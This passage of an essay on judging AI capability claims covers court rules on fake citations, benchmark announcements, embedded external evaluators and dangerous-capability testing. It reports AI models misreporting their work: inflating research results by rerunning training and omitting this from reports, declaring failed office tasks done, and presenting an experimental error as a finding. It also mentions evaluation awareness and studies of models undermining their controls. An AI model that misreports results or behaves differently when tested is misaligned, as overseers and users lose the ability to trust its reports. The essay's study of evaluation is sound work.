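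The 97% and 15.4% figures are both less reliable than they look. Gemini 3 Flash also helped to build the test, which may have given it an advantage. Some claims counted as unsupported are true in substance. One described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", while the decision gave only the offence's section number. A practising lawyer would probably accept the description.

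Demir and Canbaz suggest combining models, since all seven erred together on only eight claims. But a majority vote would not help much. At least four models were wrong on 158 claims, so the majority was right about 95% of the time, slightly less often than Gemini 3 Flash alone. Flagging a claim whenever any model rejected it would catch more errors but raise more false alarms.

### Certificates, declarations and penalties

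Several American courts now have rules specifically for AI or false citations. Florida's Supreme Court amended Rule 2.515 on May 28, 2026, after hallucinations in filings became a serious concern, as Rabb (2026) reports in *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*. Lawyers there must certify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515*.

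A broader rule in Connecticut courts requires lawyers and self-represented litigants to independently verify all AI-generated citations, authorities and evidence, and those who ignore it can lose their case (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit now requires a person to review every filing that uses AI, a step that Henderson (2026) calls unprecedented in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. In Pennsylvania, a committee advising the state's Supreme Court was still considering a verification rule in November, according to the Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026).

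A certificate of this kind would add little to Rule 11 for lawyers in federal trial courts. It could still remove the excuse of not knowing the risk and remind a busy lawyer to check. But a lawyer who signs a filing without reading the cases, as LoDuca did in *Mata*, could also sign a certificate without checking them.

Courts disagree more about whether lawyers should disclose their use of AI. New York's courts do not require disclosure, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026), but an October guide tells lawyers to verify every citation and document the check. If documenting each check takes a minute, a lawyer filing a 20-citation brief loses 20 of the 50 minutes saved.

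In interim proposals from early 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, treated lawyers' arguments differently from evidence. Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* reports that written arguments would need no declaration if they named the lawyer who took professional responsibility for them, but that for trial witness statements, lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI. The council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) exempted minor help such as transcription and spell checking.

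The council's final recommendation was that witnesses and experts declare any use of AI in preparing their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the council wants this in a practice direction, which supplements the court rules. Singling out evidence makes sense because nobody can check what a witness would have said without the software, whereas an opponent can look up a cited case whether or not AI supplied it.

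In *Ayinde*, the English High Court held that a public reprimand is unlikely to be enough for a lawyer who files false citations, except in exceptional circumstances, and that judges will probably need to refer the lawyer to a regulator. A court can also make the lawyer pay for the other side's wasted work. Contempt of court carries up to two years in prison, but carelessness is not enough to prove it; the lawyer must have known the material was false or not honestly believed it was true.

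The court also required managing partners and the heads of barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure that their lawyers follow the rules. Judges in later cases can ask whether they took those steps. English professional bodies had published guidance about AI's false output by January 2024, but this had not stopped fake citations from reaching the courts.

Most of the newer rules date from 2026, and there is little evidence on whether they work. *Who Checks the Citations?* describes sanctions as reactive and unevenly applied, and counts of known cases can't show whether sanctions deter anyone. Researchers could test Florida's rule by comparing random samples of filings from before and after the change with samples from the same months in a state that kept its old rules.

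Insurance helps only after a client has suffered a loss. A lawyer's liability policy may compensate someone whose case failed because of a careless filing, but it cannot reopen the case, and such policies commonly exclude court fines. An insurer could encourage lawyers to check their filings by charging careful firms less, if the discount were worth more than the time spent checking.

### Safeguards that work when the seller is wrong

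Some of these safeguards protect a lawyer only if the seller's claims are true, while others work even if the product is much worse than advertised.

| Safeguard | Does it depend on a seller's claim? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's own test results | Yes, unless outsiders can repeat the test | The seller chose the task |
| Buyer's own test | No | The product may change afterwards |
| Answers linked to source passages | Partly, because the software selects the passages | It may leave out the passage that matters |
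| Citation-checking software | Yes, on the claims made for the checker | Missed errors and false alarms |
| Reading every cited case in a separate database | No | It takes time and won't find omitted cases |
| Certificates and declarations | No | People can sign without checking |
| Sanctions, discipline and insurance | No | They come after the harm |

Citation-checking software needs particular care because a firm that relies on it is trusting one seller's claim instead of another's. The firm should ask for the checker's recall on each type of error, since a product that finds every invented case may still miss a third of the misrepresented ones. It should also ask whether the checker uses the same model or database as the drafting tool. If it does, both products may make the same mistake about a case, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the citation is correct.

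## How far the legal record applies to claims about frontier models

A law firm can test a contract-review product on its own contracts before relying on it, but someone reading about a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) often has little more than the developer's announcement. The legal record gives that reader reason to doubt the announcement. However, most of that record concerns older and weaker software, and people who dismissed claims about AI have also been badly wrong.

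### The case for applying it

Like the companies that ran contests between their own software and lawyers, frontier developers need customers and investors, and they choose which results to announce. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 model, reports headline scores of 98% on the hardest level of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a model to work out unfamiliar environments, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, the outside group behind ARC-AGI-3, adds that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI's claims therefore have better support than LawGeex or CaseCrunch could offer for theirs.

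The announcement also calls Astra's software engineering state of the art, but an outside measurement contradicts that claim. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra ranks first overall with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Because there are so many benchmarks, a developer can often find some on which its model leads.

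Even an honest overall score may be a poor guide to how well a model does a particular job. Epoch AI's staff gave models some of their own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested their successors. The two were almost level on the benchmark index, but on the real tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

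Those tasks come from one organisation, so the 17-point gap may not hold elsewhere. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in eleven fields including law. A buyer would need to know which set of tasks is more like the work they want done.

Some of the mistakes were also hard to see. In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up would have been misled about those abilities, and would have had to check the experiment's set-up to find the mistake.

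### When models write up their own results

A second Epoch AI study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), tested whether models could do original research. The group asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used for such work, and no internet access. The group compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the published method.

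Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain when assessed generously. It also made training much slower, and the researchers put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Both models still wrote reports that implied success.

They did this partly by repeating almost identical training runs. Suppose a new method has no effect, and scores vary from run to run around the old average with a standard deviation of one point. A single run will on average show no gain, but the best of ten will on average score about 1.5 points above the old average by luck. A published average rises for a similar reason when sellers with poor results withdraw from a benchmark. The records of the models' work show that both recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its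 report, and Sol left its reruns out of its report.

Owen and Bye don't know whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. Either way, a person has to check every result. If developers let models write up their own experiments, exaggeration can enter a claim before anyone in marketing sees it.

The study covers only one research problem, and its result does not contradict every optimistic claim about AI research. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that AI could automate "a major component" of AI research. His evidence was about coding. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on a standard programming benchmark, and most people he met at frontier laboratories now wrote their code entirely through AI. His claim can be true even if no model can yet carry a research project from idea to result. A headline that left out the word "component"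 would change the claim, much as the 2011 headline about "armies of expensive lawyers" changed the claim about document review.

False reports of success also occur in ordinary office work. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* tests agents on tasks that require several business applications. In one analysis of failed tasks, Anthropic's Opus had reported the task as done in 72% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Google's Gemini in 91%. Zapier sells automation software and wrote the test, and these models are no longer the newest. But a user who relied on the agents' reports would have missed most of these failures.

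### The case against

The older legal products failed for reasons that do not apply to today's models. The nationality program could not decide whether someone had "good character" because its developers had no rule for it. STAIRS missed letters about "the unfortunate incident" because it matched words rather than meanings. A language model can at least attempt the first task and handles the second easily. The older products' failures are therefore weak evidence about what a frontier model can do.

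The legal cases are also skewed toward failures, because people write about a robot lawyer that sent out useless letters but seldom about a pension program that saved civil servants time. Nobody has worked out what share of legal software companies' capability claims were false, so the record can't supply a base rate for legal AI, let alone for frontier models.

Doubters have also made large errors. Almost 3,000 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 forecast that AI might be able to download and fine-tune an open-source language model by itself as soon as 2028, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. By March 2026, researchers were already grading agents on a very similar task. In *POSTTRAINBENCH*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant without human help.

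Findings about what models can't do also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the first results suggested that AI struggled to learn from experience. Later that year, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reported that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models improved substantially over ten games. Anyone still citing the July result in December would have understated what current models could do. Epoch AI's studies of real work and research may soon become outdated too. Its staff have already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

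The biggest surprises came in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption in computer science that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Many other results depended on it. Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the work came with a computer-checked proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A reader who had learned from DoNotPay to discount all bold announcements would have been wrong about this one.

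Some forecasters have changed their minds because of the year's progress. The AI Futures Project (2026), in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The change shows that informed people think they were too cautious, but it is weaker evidence than the mathematics because the new forecast has not come true yet and could be too early.

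### Proofs and legal memos

Readers could quickly believe the refutation because it was written in Lean, a program for checking proofs. An author, human or AI, writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language. A small core program then tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step does not. Anyone with the files can repeat the check, so the developer's honesty and incentives don't matter.

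People still have to read the formal statement of the theorem, since Lean will accept a correct proof of something slightly different, and some problems take more expertise to check than others. In November physicists affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, notes that OpenAI had picked the physicists and had not released the 1,147-page written proof. When a developer publishes the formal files, other experts can read the statement themselves instead of relying on the experts the developer chose.

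A proof checker also verifies only part of some announcements. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Lean can confirm the proof, but not how long it took or how much help people gave. To judge speed or autonomy, a reader also needs the company's records.

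A legal memo has no such checker. Checking 20 citations at eight minutes each and searching for omitted cases for an hour would take a lawyer three hours and 40 minutes, and another competent lawyer might still disagree with the memo's conclusion.

| Output | Who can check it | Main cost of checking | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Anyone with the files | Computer time, plus an expert's reading of the statement | How the AI produced it |
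| New training method | A research team | GPU time and a close look at the records | Whether it works on other models |
| Legal memo | A lawyer who knows the field | Hours of reading | Points on which lawyers disagree |

How easily a task can be checked probably affects how well AI does it, as well as the claims made about it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents have made progress on research tasks whose success is easy to verify, but argues that success in much of research is not easy to verify. An experiment at Anthropic fits this pattern. Agents worked on ten faults in language models, such as deceiving or flattering users, each with a measurable score, and their methods did better than ideas from experienced researchers. On Epoch AI's own work, too, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that depend on judgment.

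A proof of a famous theorem is therefore strong evidence that a model can do mathematics, but only modest evidence that it can advise a client. Likewise, a bad legal memo is no reason to doubt a proof that Lean has checked. The legal record applies best to frontier claims about things that resemble the memo, such as open-ended research, business strategy or the model's own safety.

Checking such work may get harder as the models improve. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) found that the model's remaining weaknesses were no longer simple errors or hallucinations and were harder to describe. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

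### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Developers have begun to give outsiders internal access so that they can check claims that nobody can check from outside. Testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while it is being trained or used within the company. Apollo, which evaluates AI systems, had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the argument is sound for any claim about how a company trains or supervises its models, since the finished model contains little evidence of either.

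In October 2026 Anthropic gave office space, company equipment and access to internal tools to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the access "employee-like" and states that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto, but Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*).

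That right mattered in November, when METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

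That report gives readers the judgment of people who saw the evidence, which is much better than a press release. Readers can't check that judgment, though, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders cannot repeat a test that relies on a company's confidential records.

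Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, doubts in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is independent at all. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR's openness about the redactions counts against the idea that it simply protects the company. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic granted the access voluntarily.

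OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On November 16, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. It may explain publicly what limits it worked under, under the terms in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

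OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. By December 4, Apollo Research was using its right to discuss the limits. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. If Apollo's final report finds no problem, readers will need to know whether the pilot allowed it to find one.

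### How much an announcement should change your mind

Some simple arithmetic shows why the source of the evidence matters so much. Imagine 1,000 claims that a developer might make, of which 300 are true. If you knew nothing else about one of them, you would give it a 30% chance of being true. Suppose developers announce a claim 90% of the time when it is true, and 60% of the time when it is false, because they are hopeful or have not tested it. They will then announce 270 true claims and 420 false ones. The chance that an announced claim is true is

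270 / (270 + 420) = 0.39, or 39%.

The announcement has raised the probability by only nine percentage points. Now start again from 30%, ignore the announcement, and suppose that an independent test passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. It will pass 270 true claims and 70 false ones, so the chance that a claim is true after passing is

270 / (270 + 70) = 0.79, or 79%.

True claims are as likely to be announced as to pass the test, but the test is more informative because most false claims fail it. If a claim is announced and passes the test, the probability that it is true rises to about 85%, assuming the test is equally reliable for announced and unannounced claims. A failed test alone lowers that probability to under 5%.

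An evaluation with heavy redactions or a narrow scope falls between the two. If false claims passed it 30% of the time, a pass would raise the probability that a claim is true from 30% to 56%. A machine-checked proof is at the other extreme, because almost no false theorem passes the check.

All these numbers are invented, but they help to locate the disagreement about the legal record. The record is mainly evidence about the 60%, the chance that a seller would announce a claim if it were false. Recent AI progress is evidence about the 30%, the chance that a claim is true before anyone announces it. Someone who has watched the past year in mathematics might reasonably start at 70% for a new mathematical claim, and the same announcement would then raise that to 78%. That person can consistently expect a lot from the technology and still learn little from press releases.

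### Questions for any announcement

These questions apply to a legal research tool as well as to a frontier model:

1. What is the task, and what result would show that the claim is false?
2. Who chose the test, and could they have left out bad results?
3. What would the realistic alternative have scored, whether that is a person, an older model or a simple rule?
4. Could the system have seen the answers beforehand?
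5. Who can check the output, and how long does it take them?
6. If outsiders evaluated the system, what could they not see or publish?
7. Which version did they test, and when?

One claim in OpenAI's announcement of Astra does well on the first question because it specifies the task, the level and the comparison. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. But the times come from simulations, and the comparison is with OpenAI's own earlier model, so a customer can't learn from this claim whether Astra is faster than a competitor or an employee. The fifth question matters most for anyone who plans to hand over real work, because Astra still falls short on more than a quarter of the benchmark, and the user would have to notice when it did.

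The fourth question exposes a problem with a newer model's result in Epoch AI's research test. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model, but its training data probably included the human researchers' paper, and it partly rebuilt their method without mentioning the paper. Owen and Bye attribute most of the score to memory.

### Dangerous capabilities

When a capability is dangerous, underclaiming is usually worse than overclaiming. A law firm that wrongly believes a claim about a research tool wastes money and may file a bad brief. But a developer that wrongly believes its model can't carry out serious cyberattacks may release it without safeguards, and it can't undo the release once attackers have used the model.

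Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 50 times as much damage as the safeguards cost, and that the safeguards would prevent it. The safeguards are then worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%. The 39% from the earlier example would be a poor basis for relying on a legal product, but far more than enough to justify the safeguards.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that Astra, which it had not yet released, was the first AI to find flaws in real software and combine them into attacks without human help. *Two Labs Crossed the Same Line and Gated the Same Half* (Linford, 2026) reports that this ability crossed OpenAI's own "critical" threshold and that the company restricted the strongest version to selected partners. Governments and software companies could not sensibly wait for an independent test before patching their systems, even if announcing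 such a frightening ability was also good advertising.

Findings that a frontier model lacks dangerous abilities need the closest scrutiny. The tester may have given up too early, just as a random sample of the BART documents turned up none of the relevant ones that the searches had missed. Apollo Research also lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the limitations of testing only the finished model. A developer that reports no evidence of danger is also making a capability claim, and should say how hard the testers looked and what they could have found.
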